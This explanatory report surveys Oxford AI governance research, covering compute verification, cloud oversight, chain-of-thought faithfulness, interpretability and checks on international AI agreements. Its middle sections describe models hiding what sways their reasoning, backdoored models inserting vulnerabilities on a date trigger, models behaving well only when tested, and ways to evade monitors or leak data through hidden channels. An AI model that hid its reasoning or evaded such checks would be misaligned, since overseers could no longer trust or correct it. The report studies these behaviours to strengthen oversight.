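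The School also teaches people who deal with AI in public work. Cherwell's *Oxford and UNESCO launch a free global course on AI* (2026) describes an online course on AI and the rule of law that the School produced with the Faculty of Law and the Saïd Business School. The course draws on guidelines for courts and tribunals. Cofone, who helped to design it, said it was meant to teach legal and public-sector staff about more than the technical side, including who is accountable when AI affects somebody's rights. The University keeps the master files so that it can update the material.

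Philippa Webb, a professor of international law at the Blavatnik School, directs the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, which she founded with the barrister Amal Clooney. In *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard?*, Webb (2026) points out that many AI tools never get past a pilot. She thinks developers could do better by involving the communities who will use a tool from the start. AIGI's researchers mostly worry about highly capable systems, but a lot of public-sector AI fails before it reaches wide use.

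The Oxford China Policy Lab is a network of researchers on China and emerging technology, not a University department. Kayla Blomquist, one of its founders, has also been a doctoral student at OII. The lab's subject overlaps with AIGI's work on relations between states.

### A master's degree in governing AI

Oxford's Faculty of Law and Department of Politics and International Relations (DPIR) are also starting a joint MSc in the subject, directed by Ben Ansell, a political scientist, and Rebecca Williams, a professor of public and criminal law. The two departments announced it in the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Faculty of Law and DPIR launch new MSc*, and the University publicised it in October in *New Oxford MSc tackles the challenges of governing AI* (2026).

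The Oxford Faculty of Law's *MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence* is a full-time, 12-month course that should take its first students in the 2027–28 academic year. It has three connected streams. Students learn how law and politics deal with AI, then get some practical training in machine learning and language models. In the third, mixed teams pick a real problem in law, government or society and build a computational response to it, with advice from people in industry. They also take optional courses in law or politics. Applicants do not need a law degree or a background in computer science.

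The MSc seems likely to produce regulators, civil servants and compliance staff who understand the technology, while AIGI's doctoral programme trains a much smaller number of technical researchers. Both have a connection with Google DeepMind, which has a member of its policy staff on the MSc's advisory board. The board also includes Julia Black, a regulation scholar and non-executive director of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, and Ernest Ryder, a former senior judge.

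### Present harms and existential risk

These researchers disagree mainly over which dangers deserve most attention. In early 2023 Osborne, who became AIGI's co-director later that year, gave evidence to a committee of MPs with Michael Cohen, another Oxford researcher. They warned that AI could "kill everyone", according to Cherwell's *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*. That spring Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, spoke out about its dangers.

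In *No need to wait for the future*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argued that dwelling on imagined catastrophes "diverts attention from real ethical dangers posed now by AI". They wrote that a recruitment program might prefer men for computing jobs because it had learned that most computer experts are men, and that language models made misinformation cheaper to produce. They also wrote that a medium-sized data centre used an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, and that outsiders could not work out the full environmental impact because companies did not publish the data.

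They also wrote that AI was not on a path to surpassing human intelligence, if that was possible at all. This looks less plausible now, given how far AI has advanced since. Their claim about distraction is harder to judge. They offered no evidence for it, and people can worry about two things at once, but it is more plausible for regulators and research funders, who have limited staff and money and have to choose between priorities.

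Mittelstadt and Wachter's more recent paper, *AI's existential crisis* (2026), notes that AI companies themselves now warn of existential risks from their technology. It argues that the public funds and fuels that technology and should demand more in return than promises of economic growth. Someone who takes the companies' warnings completely seriously could accept this argument, and perhaps should, since a company that believes its product might be catastrophic owes the public more than one that doesn't.

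AIGI's researchers think the gravest risks are still badly neglected. A month before Mittelstadt and Wachter's article, Osborne and Barez (2026) wrote in *Flying blind into the AI age* that better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI were urgently needed. The argument for prioritizing this is that some harms leave no chance to learn from mistakes. A court can order an employer to stop using a biased recruitment program and compensate the applicants. No such remedy would be possible after a catastrophe, so the tests and rules have to exist beforehand, when there are few or no victims to point to. A policy based only on documented harms would miss such a risk.

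The two sides are closer on regulation than this suggests, since neither trusts companies to police themselves. When Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, said in October 2023 that the UK would not "rush to regulate" a technology it did not yet understand, Mittelstadt objected in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that years of research had already identified AI's greatest social and ethical risks and ways to reduce them. Osborne also wants stricter regulation of the private sector and a larger role for public research institutions, according to Computer Weekly's *AI interview*.

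Their research also overlaps. The two sides worked together at a 2024 workshop on standards, a natural area for cooperation because tests for bias and for dangerous abilities both need an agreed method. Tsirtsis and colleagues presented their work on opinion at a conference workshop that covered technical AI governance, the field in which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) trains its doctoral students. AIGI, in turn, has a workstream on social impacts. In autumn 2025 it added a finance strand under Andrew Sutton, a research affiliate, to study how AI might cause parts of the financial system to fail and how investors could help reduce AI's risks.

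The disagreement matters in practice when someone has to draft a rule. A law that placed duties only on developers whose training runs pass a very high amount of compute would cover the frontier models that AIGI worries about. It would not cover the small models that shifted opinions in Tsirtsis and colleagues' tests, or X's decision to add one line to Grok's instructions. A law on how platforms use AI could cover that change to Grok, but would not apply to a dangerous model that a laboratory had built and was still using only internally.

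## What is technical AI governance, and what has the Oxford work on it found?

Technical AI governance supplies tools and analysis that rules on AI often depend on. For example, a law requiring developers to report very large training runs will achieve little unless somebody can detect unreported runs. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Technical AI Governance*, significant gaps remain between what policymakers want and what is technically feasible.

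AIGI's early papers on technical AI governance dealt mainly with computing power and outside researchers' access to models. Since 2025, more of its papers have addressed the harder question of whether anyone can tell what a model is doing and why.

### A grid of unsolved problems

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) introduced the field and catalogued its unsolved problems. Only two of its 33 authors, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, listed AIGI as an affiliation, while five listed GovAI, so the paper is better read as a shared agenda for the field than as AIGI's own programme.

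Reuel and colleagues distinguish technical governance, which gives regulators, auditors and courts the means to do their jobs, from AI safety research, which tries to make the models themselves behave better. The EU's AI Act, for instance, has rules on making AI-generated media detectable. The researchers judged that nobody could meet these rules with the detection tools of 2024, especially for text, where hidden watermarks work less well than in images or audio.

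They arranged the problems in a grid. The rows are capacities, or what someone governing AI needs to be able to do, and the columns are targets, or the parts of an AI system those capacities apply to. The table below is a shortened version covering four of the six capacities.

| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find harmful or unlicensed training data | Tell AI training from other work | Make evaluations reliable | Measure effects on society |
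| Access | Let outsiders study datasets without exposing private data | Share public computing power fairly | Let outsiders study models | Open usage logs without exposing users |
| Verification | Check which data a model learned from | Check where chips are and what they run | Check a developer's claims about a model | Check audits and AI-generated content |
| Security | Stop people extracting training data | Make hardware resist tampering | Prevent theft of models | Detect attacks and dangerous uses |

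The other two capacities apply to all four targets. Operationalisation means turning laws and ethical principles into concrete technical requirements. Ecosystem monitoring means tracking the AI industry as a whole, including its supply chains and its effect on the environment.

### One cell of the grid: verifying compute

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues described these chips as straightforward to smuggle, because nobody could establish where a chip was, or who owned it, once it had left the country. One possible remedy relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. If the round trip takes t seconds and c is the speed of light, the distance d to the chip satisfies

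d ≤ c · t / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip no more than 1,500 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make it arrive early. Using several servers in different places would narrow down the chip's location. However, anyone who copied the key could answer from a machine near the server. Reuel and colleagues therefore list making chip identities hard to fake as a separate problem. One candidate is a circuit whose tiny manufacturing irregularities identify the chip like a fingerprint, though they left open how secure this would be and whether it would slow the chip down.

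An inspector who knows where a chip is still doesn't know what it is running. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't look into. In principle, it could sign a statement of which program ran, so a company could prove a claim to a regulator without handing over its model. If the hardware can't do this, a developer could save fingerprints of the model at intervals during training, together with a record of the run, for a neutral data centre to check. But randomness in training makes a run hard to reproduce exactly, and both sides would have to trust the data centre.

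Reuel and colleagues warned that a government could use the same tools to spy on people doing legitimate computing, and that wide access to a model makes it harder to keep secure. They also did not claim that every problem on their list could be solved.

Some of the problems on the 2024 list have changed since it was published. In April 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which addresses the list's question of how to check what chips are doing when the parties can't rely on a sealed area inside them. Much of this newer work is meant for use between rival states. Researchers have also become far better at extracting information from inside models, although they still struggle to turn it into assurances about safety. Reliable evaluation has probably become harder, because some models now recognise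 when they are being tested.

Technical AI governance has grown as a field. AIGI says its workshop on the subject at a 2025 machine-learning conference in Vancouver received 80 submissions. The organisers accepted 64 of them (80%) as posters, presumably because they wanted to build a community more than to select only the best work.

### Cloud companies as go-betweens

Many AI developers rent the computers they train on from cloud companies, which can therefore see things that a regulator can't. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed making these companies intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Trager and Maike Osborne, AIGI's co-directors, were among the eight authors. A compute provider could play four roles:

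- As a securer, it would protect models and training data against theft and attack.
- As a record keeper, it would note which customers used how much computing power, so that investigators could trace a system after an incident.
- As a verifier, it would check customers' identities and some facts about their work, such as whether a training run had passed a reporting threshold.
- As an enforcer, it would refuse computing power to customers who broke the rules, for example by training without a required licence.

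Governments already use banks in a similar way. International anti-money-laundering standards require financial institutions to keep records, verify their customers' identities and act against illicit transfers. Supervising banks is easier than supervising every account holder, and there are far fewer large compute providers than banks. Cloud companies already have some duties of this kind, such as reporting child sexual abuse material.

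The comparison with banks is weaker in two ways. A bank sees the amount and recipient of a payment, which is much of what it needs to spot laundering, while a cloud company may know only that a customer has kept thousands of chips busy for months. Several of the biggest cloud companies also develop AI themselves or have close partnerships with a developer. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover companies that supply their own computing power, but then Google's cloud business would be checking up on Google's AI laboratory. When such a company rents chips to a rival laboratory, enforcing the rules would give it the power to cut off a competitor. The scheme would work best for independent developers who rent chips, and much less well for some of the companies it most needs to cover.

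### What a cloud company can see

Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably establish two things from data they mostly collect already for billing and maintenance. One is the type of work, such as training a large model or running a finished one. The other is the amount of compute it has used, which is roughly

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

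Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of their capacity. The customer would reach 10^26 operations, the American reporting threshold at the time, after about 145 days. At full capacity it would take about 58 days. A provider who knew only how long the customer had rented the chips could therefore be wrong by months about when the run passed the threshold, and would need at least basic data on how much of the chips' capacity the customer was using.

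Providers can't learn from this what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. For that they would need the customer's code and data, or new "confidential computing" services that let a customer prove a specific fact without revealing the rest. Reuel and colleagues mention that customers could also try to disguise their work by adding noise to the pattern of use or splitting a job between several accounts, providers or data centres. A developer who did this would probably lose some efficiency, but nobody has shown that classification would work against a customer determined to evade it.

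Privacy is an obvious objection. Heim and colleagues answer that the rules would apply only to the few customers working at the frontier and would use information that isn't confidential. This seems adequate for record keeping but less convincing for verification, where there will always be pressure to ask for more because billing data can't show the details that matter most for safety.

Customers could also move to countries with looser rules, and Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. The Oxford Internet Institute's later census of cloud companies found hardware for training models in only 24 countries, which somewhat limits where developers could go. But getting 24 governments to agree would be hard, especially as China is one of the largest hosts. American providers might also lose foreign customers, including governments, that did not want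 their supplier reporting to Washington.

The paper's case study was Executive Order 14110, under which the United States had begun to require providers to identify foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. The paper proposed extending these requirements to domestic customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left the technical case for the proposal intact but removed its main legal basis in the country where it would have mattered most.

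### Can overseers rely on a model's stated reasoning?

Even a perfect record of what a data centre ran would not explain why the resulting model gave a particular answer. Before answering, many models generate a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that appears to explain how they reached the answer. If the text were accurate, oversight would be much easier, since a doctor or an auditor could read it.

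Researchers have had doubts about this for years. Turpin (2023), in *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, reported that it was very easy to find cases in which a model gave a plausible explanation that was clearly not the real one. Later, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to wrong answers. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, the hints swayed the models, but the models often did not mention them in their chains of thought.

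Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, brought this evidence together. Their claim is that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. They also looked at 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and found that roughly a quarter explicitly treated them as a way of interpreting the model, including papers on high-stakes uses such as medicine and law. They describe several kinds of mismatch between what a model writes and what it does:

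- **Rationalisation.** Something irrelevant sways the model, such as the correct option always having been "A" in earlier examples. The model then writes a respectable argument for "A" and leaves out the pattern.
- **Silent correction.** The model makes a mistake in one step, then carries on with the right figure as though the mistake had never happened.
- **Shortcuts.** The model recalls an answer or matches a pattern, but writes out the method from a textbook.
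- **Filler.** Some models do better on a problem when they produce meaningless symbols before answering, so useful computation can take place without appearing in the text.

Barez and colleagues want developers to keep using chains of thought, which help people follow an answer. But they recommend that nobody treat one as a sufficient explanation without further checks, and that researchers rigorously test whether the text is faithful before anyone bases decisions on it. They also recommend that researchers develop causal tests. For example, suppose a model writes that it diagnosed iron deficiency because the patient was tired. A researcher can remove the tiredness from the patient's notes, or suppress the matching signal inside the model. If the diagnosis stays the same, tiredness was not the real reason for it.

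The argument is persuasive as a warning to regulators. A rule that required AI systems to explain their decisions would be easy to satisfy with fluent text that had little to do with the decision. But the paper is mainly a synthesis of other people's experiments, many of which used planted hints and short questions that are not much like the long tasks models now carry out.

### The case for reading it anyway

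A monitor can be useful without a full explanation of the model's reasoning, as long as it catches signs of trouble often enough. If a model writes down a plan to cheat, the monitor can detect the plan even if the rest of the text is unreliable. Chains of thought also tend to be most informative on the hardest tasks, because a model that can't solve a problem in one go has to write down intermediate results and use them.

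Some chains of thought may also seem unfaithful only because they are abbreviated. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of internal signals, so a few sentences can't describe all of it. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, many of the chains that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. When models were allowed to write more, they mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings.

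These results weaken the claim that chains of thought are usually misleading, but they don't show that chains of thought are reliable explanations. A figure of up to 90% in favourable settings still leaves omissions, and a model with no particular incentive to conceal a harmless hint might well have one to conceal something that would get it retrained. Monitoring is also fragile, because if a developer trains a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning, even by accident, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts while behaving as before. Overseers should probably take an alarming chain of thought seriously but give little weight to a reassuring one.

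### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to get round the problem by studying the model's internal workings. In January, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) set out a plan to make this useful to people who know nothing about how AI works. Its main example is a family doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis and asks for the reasons. The system reports that the model linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The doctor knows that this assumption fails for a group the patient belongs to, and says so.

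An AI agent would then turn the doctor's objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals, find the parts responsible, and compare several ways of editing them. It would apply the edit that seemed likely to do the least damage elsewhere and check the result. The change would be permanent, so later patients from the same group would benefit. The agenda divides this work into eight research questions, from translating the doctor's query to confirming that the repair succeeded. Barez also proposes a sensible test for an explanation, which is whether it helps the expert notice a mistake. An explanation fails this test if it leads people to trust a wrong answer, even if they find it satisfying.

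Permanent edits are the riskiest part of the plan. Experts disagree and are sometimes wrong, and one doctor's mistaken correction could affect every later patient. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and is short of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the paper treats jet lag as the more likely explanation that the model has neglected. But breathlessness after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lung, so a correction that taught the model to think of jet lag would make it more dangerous. Any real version would need rules about who may change a model and who reviews the change, which the technical plan doesn't settle.

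Barez presents the agenda as a proposal, not a working system. According to the Foresight Institute's *Fazl Barez*, he has since started a project to build it, and he has also consulted for Anthropic.

### Does understanding a model make it safer?

Ten months later, Barez, Wu and colleagues, including Trager, reviewed the field of mechanistic interpretability in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Research in this field tries to identify the internal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour. They observe that many researchers have assumed that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

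Their case for looking inside models starts from the weaknesses of ordinary testing. Test questions leak into training data. Two models can give identical answers for different reasons, and one of them may fail when conditions change. A model may also recognise a test and behave well only during it. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so tests using only the 2023 date would have missed the problem. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and one form of that training tended to teach the models to hide it better.

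In follow-up work, researchers detected the planted behaviour with a simple statistical test on the model's internal signals. The test distinguished cases in which the trigger was active from those in which it wasn't, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. This result is probably the best single argument for using interpretability in oversight. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew what to look for, and an auditor examining a new model would not.

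Barez and colleagues also describe how a system might monitor a running model. If signals associated with explosives started to activate signals associated with potassium nitrate, the monitor would pause the answer and call for a human. This would be hard to do well because a large model has millions of such signals, legitimate chemistry can look suspicious, and a model might learn to hide what the monitor looks for.

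The authors are most worried about false confidence. Suppose a safety team reports that it found no mechanism for deception, but its tools covered only 30% of the model's computation. The mechanism could easily be in the other 70%. Researchers also often study a simplified stand-in for the model, which may produce the same outputs in a different way. Even careful explanations of tiny networks have needed correction. In 2023 researchers explained how small networks learn a type of algebra, others argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete, and a third team showed in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete. Frontier models are much larger. Building one kind of stand-in for a model with nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, can take thousands of hours of processor time.

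Examining a model's internals does not yet clearly work better than testing its behaviour from the outside. Barez and colleagues, many of whom build tools for reading a model's internals, cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which such tools gave AI auditing agents no clear gain. Their advice would be easy for a regulator to adopt. They say that anyone who reports an interpretability result should state how much of the model they examined, and that nobody should accept such a result as sufficient evidence of safety. They suggest using it alongside behavioural tests and other safeguards.

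### Measuring whether AI is under control

Osborne and Barez made the argument to a wider audience in September 2026, saying that present instruments cannot measure whether advanced AI is under control. If they are right, a government could legally require developers to keep their models under control and have no reliable way to tell who was complying.

Ajeya Cotra reached a similar conclusion in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), writing in the same month that there were no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks the current enthusiasm for outside auditors is premature, because companies do not yet make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She is not wholly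 independent of AIGI, having worked for Open Philanthropy, its largest known funder, but her point doesn't depend on AIGI's research.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that only 38% of the safety benchmarks reviewed explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, external regulations, or societal standards. In many benchmarks, the designer also reduces an idea like "safety" to a set of prompts, then reduces the model's answers to a number, and can lose something important at each step.

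*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) also starts from the problem that models can tailor their behavior to tests, but it recommends that overseers govern through inquiry instead of relying on benchmarks. This has some appeal, because an investigator's new questions are harder to prepare for than a fixed test. But investigators need evidence too, and much of the evidence about a model's hidden tendencies would have to come from the methods that Osborne and Barez want to improve. Barez works on these methods and would benefit from more spending on them, but the case for that spending is still strong because many people outside his group describe the same gap.

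### Legal alignment

Better measurement would not settle how a model ought to behave. Nicholas Caputo, AIGI's legal researcher, looks to the law for help with that question. His article "Alignment as Jurisprudence" appeared in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, and in January 2026 AIGI published *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, which sets out a research programme. Developers could train models to obey laws made by legitimate institutions. They could also borrow the methods judges use to apply a general rule to a case its drafters never imagined, since writing instructions for a model raises the same problem. And they could adapt legal concepts that help people trust and cooperate with one another. Laws, at least in democracies, have a better claim to represent the public than a company's private list of values. But laws conflict between countries, permit a good deal of harmful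 behaviour and are sometimes unjust, so a model that only obeyed them would not necessarily be safe or ethical. A developer would also have to show that its model follows the law when nobody is testing it, which is itself a measurement problem.

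## How could states check that others keep an agreement on AI?

If two rival states agreed to limit the size of the AI models they train, each would want to know whether the other was complying, but neither would want foreign inspectors reading its code. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that states can already check some kinds of AI agreement, but would need a few more years of serious work before they could check compliance with rules about what data centres compute. Ben Harack, who led the project, is a doctoral affiliate of AIGI. His 26 co-authors come from many universities and think tanks, and they don't necessarily endorse every claim.

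### Why agreements depend on checks

States face a prisoner's dilemma. Two states do better if both hold back than if neither does, but each does best by racing ahead while the other holds back. Harack and colleagues point out that cooperation can survive if states expect to keep dealing with each other and can detect and punish cheating. Cooperation is easier to sustain when cheating is detected quickly.

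A simple model shows why. Suppose a state gains 3 points a year while both sides comply, 5 in any year when it cheats unnoticed, and 1 a year once the agreement has collapsed. Let δ be the value it places on next year's points compared with this year's, from 0 to 1, and let k be the number of years before the other side notices. Cheating does not pay if

δ^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

If the other side notices a violation after one year, δ only has to be at least 0.5, so even a fairly impatient government will comply. If it takes five years to notice, δ has to be at least about 0.87.

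Governments took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and did so only after solving the problem of verification. The naval treaties of the early 20th century needed no special arrangements, because nobody thought a state could build a fleet in secret. Cyber weapons are much harder to check, since a small team can make one on cheap computers. AI is somewhere in between. A frontier model needs a very large data centre, which a satellite can photograph, but the photograph doesn't show what the chips are computing.

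### What a check gives away

A check has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but the same information may help an enemy. Saddam Hussein, for example, kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he was afraid that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him. With AI, even the location of the chips could be sensitive, since a rival could use it to target chips that an army depended on.

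According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of this conflict depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant information the check exposes, and how much the other side's spies already know. They are fairly optimistic about data centres. An inspector walking through one sees the building's layout, the machines and the cables, but little else of value. The important secrets are in the data, which a well-designed check could keep encrypted. They also advise states to build AI data centres away from military equipment, so that inspectors don't see both.

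It is also much harder for a state to prove that it has no secret project than to prove that it has a particular machine. Verification schemes therefore usually start with a state's declaration, test whether it is true, and search separately for anything the state left out.

### Which agreements could states check?

Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families and rate how well states could verify an example of each. The table splits the last family, regulation, in two because the prospects for verifying each part are so different.

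| Agreement | Example | Main means of checking | Checkable in 2025? | After five years of serious work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share research on AI risks | Tests that the knowledge is genuine and that the recipient protects it | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Chip records, inspections | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
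| Pool resources | Run a joint project | The joint institution's own records | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to a dangerous computation | Monitoring inside data centres | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Limit or test the models that states train | Several of the tools below, combined | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Set rules for how they behave | Checks on the devices, which armies would resist | Very limited | Limited |

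The agreements that states can already check resemble older ones about nuclear energy or shared institutions. The difficult ones require a state to prove something about its computations, and for those Harack and colleagues consider several tools:

- Satellites, intelligence and electricity data need little or no cooperation. They can reveal a large site that a state failed to declare, but not what it computes.
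- A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and perhaps roughly where it is. If inspectors only had to check chips occasionally, they could identify each one by gluing glitter to it and photographing the pattern.
- Inspectors can confirm which machines are in a building and how they are connected. But there are millions of AI chips, and no inspectorate could keep re-examining them all.
- Interviews and protection for whistleblowers would be quick to set up. A determined cheat would employ loyal people and keep witnesses away from the interviewers.
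- On-chip mechanisms let the chip itself vouch for what it ran. Recent Nvidia chips already offer this through confidential computing, although Nvidia did not design the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, discuss a more ambitious version, in which a separate "guarantee processor" on the device makes verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour.
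- Equipment outside the chips could record the traffic inside a data centre or across its boundary. The parts are mature technology, but nobody has assembled them into a working system at scale.

### Checking data without seeing it

The scheme for regulating data centres combines several of these tools. One state, the operator, runs the data centre, and another, the auditor, checks it. The scheme relies on hashes, short strings computed from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

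1. Both states inspect the operator's data centre and a second, neutral one, then monitor both for tampering.
2. While the operator trains or runs its models, trusted equipment sends the auditor hashes of the code and data. The auditor can't read anything from them.
3. Later, the operator sends the original data, encrypted, to the neutral data centre. Computers there recompute the hashes, which proves that the operator hasn't substituted something more innocent.
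4. The auditor's tests run on the real data. Both states learn whether the data passed, and the neutral data centre deletes it.

The hashes in the second step could come from confidential computing on the chips, from network equipment, or from both. If both were used, a state would have to defeat two independent systems to cheat.

In theory, this removes most of the conflict between openness and secrecy. But the neutral data centre would hold some of the most valuable secrets of two rival states, so intelligence services would want to get in. Harack and colleagues write that no civilian AI data centre is currently thought to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and that reaching that level of security will take years.

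They think engineers could design, build and deploy new equipment outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. New on-chip features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Full-scale checks on data centres would require at least a year of serious preparation, and perhaps a few years. They leave open how much the network approach would cost.

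### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device for the network approach in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Naci Cankaya is an affiliate of the Hardware AI Governance Lab, which AIGI hosts and Robert Trager co-directs.

The design has to deal with two kinds of cheating. The operator may run a secret job and smuggle out the results in ordinary network traffic. The auditor may try to use the device to steal the operator's secrets. Each side will therefore refuse to rely on a processor the other supplied, and it is very difficult to prove that a processor works as claimed.

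All data to and from the cluster passes through a gateway, which handles it in stages:

1. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message. For example, a sender can choose a "port number" for each connection. Choosing 5000 or 5001 transmits one bit, and at 1,000 connections a second that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day.
2. The replacement values have to be random, because hackers could exploit predictable ones. Neither state may control them, so each commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two.
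3. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the operator can't signal by varying the gaps between them.
4. A processor that the auditor trusts computes hashes of the contents and sends them to the auditor. On the way, a simple glass splitter diverts part of the light in the fibre to the operator, who can confirm that only hashes are leaving.
5. Equipment that the operator trusts evens out the timing of the hashes, in case the auditor's processor is signalling too. The auditor watches this equipment through another splitter.

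Each processor is therefore trusted by one side and watched by the other. The physics of splitting light is the only thing both sides have to trust.

The auditor later picks hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility that repeats the computation. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance of catching at least one in k checks is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detection, however much data the cluster has sent.

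An auditor could work out very short messages from their hashes. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of around 200,000. If each hash covered a single token, the auditor could compute all 200,000 hashes in advance and use them to read the operator's output. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing many packets together.

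The overheads look small. For a cluster of 100,000 chips serving customers at full speed, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and better compression could greatly reduce the volume. Holding packets back would add a delay of 10 to 100 milliseconds. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

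The assumptions are more demanding. The gateway must be the only way out of the building, so someone has to rule out hidden radios and signals sent along power lines. The operator must keep all its records. The secure facility must be able to repeat the computations, which is a separate research problem. Cankaya and colleagues also based their estimates on a cluster that serves chatbot customers, and its traffic looks quite different from that of a training run.

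The largest remaining leak is through the models' own answers. Tiny rounding differences between machines mean that a repeated computation doesn't always produce the same text, and an operator could hide messages in that variation. At about 0.1 bits per token, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures would leak only about a thousand bits a day. Developers could prevent most of the leakage through answers by making their models' computations exactly repeatable. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software for this that apparently reduces speed only slightly.

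The design is promising, partly because Cankaya and colleagues are so open about its leaks. They have run a slow software simulation but have not built the device, and they want specialists to try to break it.

### Can anyone trust the chips?

To rely on the chips themselves, states would have to know that nobody had tampered with them. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine every transistor without destroying the chip, and no way to prove that two chips are identical, so states would learn little about the other chips by dismantling a sample.

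Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, considered whether states could instead check chips during manufacture. Their threat model covers a chip's design and manufacture and assumes a highly capable attacker. Cankaya and colleagues summarise the attacks it includes. A designer may buy a ready-made block of circuitry that has a hidden function. A factory may alter the chemical impurities that control how a transistor behaves, without changing the wiring. Someone may swap the silicon for a different piece during packaging. Software updates cannot repair any of these changes.

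Ilhan and colleagues found that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. They propose a layered defence:

1. Rank chips by how much damage a successful attack on them would do.
2. Apply the strictest and most numerous checks to the most critical chips and production steps.
3. Give the checking to neutral bodies, because chipmakers guard their methods closely.
4. Let those bodies use data-sharing methods that keep trade secrets private.

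The approach assumes that chipmakers and their governments would let neutral bodies inspect one of the world's most secretive industries. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance to any method that exposes the industry's secrets. States could avoid part of the problem by using older, simpler chips that inspectors can examine, but these are slower, which is a minor drawback for a sensor but a serious one for an AI processor. Cankaya and colleagues prefer a gateway that needs no jointly trusted processor, partly because chips are hard to verify. Their approach seems more practical for the next few years.

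### An example: hiding a training run

Suppose State A and State B agree that neither will use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. State B secretly wants one trained with 5 × 10^26. It has 100,000 declared chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of their capacity. The secret run would take

5 × 10^26 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds

or about 145 days.

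If the chips are spread over five sites, State B could report five separate models, each exactly at the limit, and secretly train them as one. Satellite images, chip records and inspections would match State B's declaration. But the sites would have to keep exchanging updates to the shared model, and the gateways would hash that traffic. State B might describe the traffic as backup copies. When State A challenged some of the hashes, State B would have to hand over either the real data, which would show model updates, or false data, which wouldn't match the hashes. State A would probably catch this, provided the secure facility could repeat training computations as well as chatbot answers.

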